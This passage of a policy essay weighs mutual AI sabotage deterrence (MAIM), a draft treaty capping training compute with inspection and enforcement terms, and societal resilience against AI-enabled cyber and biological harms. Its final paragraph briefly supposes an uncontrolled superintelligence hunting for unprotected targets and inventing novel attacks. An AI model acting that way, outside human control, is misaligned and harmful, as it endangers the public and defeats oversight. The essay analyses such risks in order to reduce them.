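AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states cannot see enough for deterrence to work. Satellites can show a gigawatt data centre, but not whether the model inside is ordinary or close to superintelligence. A better algorithm could transform the project without changing the building. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the company's progress, and a foreign spy would usually know less.

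Big data centres are vulnerable today because they depend on exposed cooling equipment and power lines, but that may change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence will depend on threats to fire missiles, which would be "dangerously unstable". An attack might also achieve little, because a state that keeps copies of its model weights elsewhere can resume work once it has replacement chips. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but by 2013 Iran had installed roughly twice as many as it had before the attack.

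The lack of a clear red line seems to be the most serious problem. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that in the nuclear case, the red line is a nuclear attack. AI models improve in many small steps, and nobody knows which step would give a country dominance. Suppose a government thinks a rival's dominance would be ten times as bad as the conflict an attack would start. On a simple calculation, it should attack once it believes the chance of dominance is above 10%. If it always attacked right at that threshold and its estimates were accurate, nine out of ten attacks would hit projects that would never have led to dominance.

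Escalation is also harder to control under MAIM than under MAD. A country with nuclear-armed submarines can wait, because it can retaliate even after an attack. AI Frontiers notes that MAIM does not rely mainly on retaliation. A state following MAIM has to strike before its rival succeeds, so waiting for better evidence could mean losing the chance to act. The target may also regard the bombing of a data centre as the start of a war, whatever the attacker intended.

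Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. On this view, the threat of sabotage will exist regardless, and governments should try to make it less dangerous. The original proposal recommends agreeing on the stages of escalation in advance, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. These measures would help. However, states have sometimes remained passive when the stakes were very high. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

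MAIM could still discourage an open race between governments. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas racing speeds them up. But MAIM would do little about a small group that retrains a downloaded model in an office, because no foreign government is likely to notice the group or risk a war to stop it.

### Writing the red line into a treaty

A treaty could define the red line in advance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and presume that anyone who broke its limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not need to judge how close a model was to dominance.

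Such a low limit also gives other countries more time. A developer secretly using 30,000 H100s for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run would break the limit on the first day, with more than three months of training left. The draft sets short deadlines to use that time. A country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council then orders a challenge inspection, the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The draft allows at most 20 of these inspections per country per year, which is enough to check specific suspicions but not to search for hidden sites.

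If the Council finds a country in violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members can take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. A member that acts has to explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop. It can't use the threat as an excuse to take territory or change a government, and other members promise not to retaliate against measured action.

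Scher and colleagues also try to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice and keep what it has built. Their draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the country must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other members could still attack a country that had left if credible evidence showed it was trying to build superintelligence. A country determined to cheat might refuse to hand over its chips, but the refusal would at least be an early and public warning.

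These terms are much weaker against the two most important members. The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and its decisions require both to agree. Either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. The other could still take Protective Actions without the Council's approval, but the treaty would then work much like MAIM, with a clearer red line and an agreed list of things to try first. Scher and colleagues mention possibly adding a "killswitch" to each country's chip clusters that the other country could use to disable them permanently. This would be less violent than bombing, but each side would have to trust the other not to use it in an unrelated crisis.

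The draft answers the fourth premise more completely than MAIM because it offers a way to settle false alarms before anyone attacks, but it also requires far more of governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it did not exist in 2025, and nothing in the voluntary American policies of 2026 suggests that Washington is close to accepting foreign inspectors.

### Preparing the likely targets

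If nobody can reach the developer, society can still reduce the harm its model causes by becoming more resilient. The chance that a project goes ahead unstopped, as given earlier, is *a*(1 − *ps*). If an unstopped project would cause harm *H*, the expected harm is *a*(1 − *ps*)*H*. Resilience reduces *H*, so it can help even when *p* or *s* is zero. It also protects people from accidents at companies that cooperate.

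In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders mainly need help finding flaws, so the benefit may have been smaller than the publicity suggested.

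After a flaw is found, every organisation that uses the software still has to install the repair. Suppose 6,000 hospitals use a vulnerable program, and every two months half of those still exposed update it. Open-weight models take roughly six months to catch up in hacking, and by then 750 hospitals would still be vulnerable. If half updated every month instead, only about 94 would be. Money for hospital technicians might therefore prevent more harm than another month of early access to the model.

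Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change, and they want institutions reformed to keep up. Their argument is a good reason not to rely entirely on controlling developers. But slow change can also hurt defenders, since hospitals adapt more slowly than criminal gangs.

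Resilience works best when an attack has to get past someone who can prepare for it. Banks can confirm large transfers by calling a known number, which stops many scams that use AI-generated voices. Hospitals can keep offline copies of their records so that ransomware does not shut them down for weeks. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus.

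Relying on defence works less well when attacking is much cheaper than defending. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example, and argue that attackers may have an advantage for a time even where defenders eventually win. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, but regulators in Britain and the United States did not authorise the first vaccines until December. An engineered virus could kill a great many people in 11 months.

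Resilience is weakest against a superintelligent system that nobody controls, because it could look for whatever its opponents had failed to protect or invent a kind of attack they had never considered. Resilience also offers little protection to people whose own government uses a secret model against them, since that government controls the police and can order around the banks and hospitals that would have to prepare.
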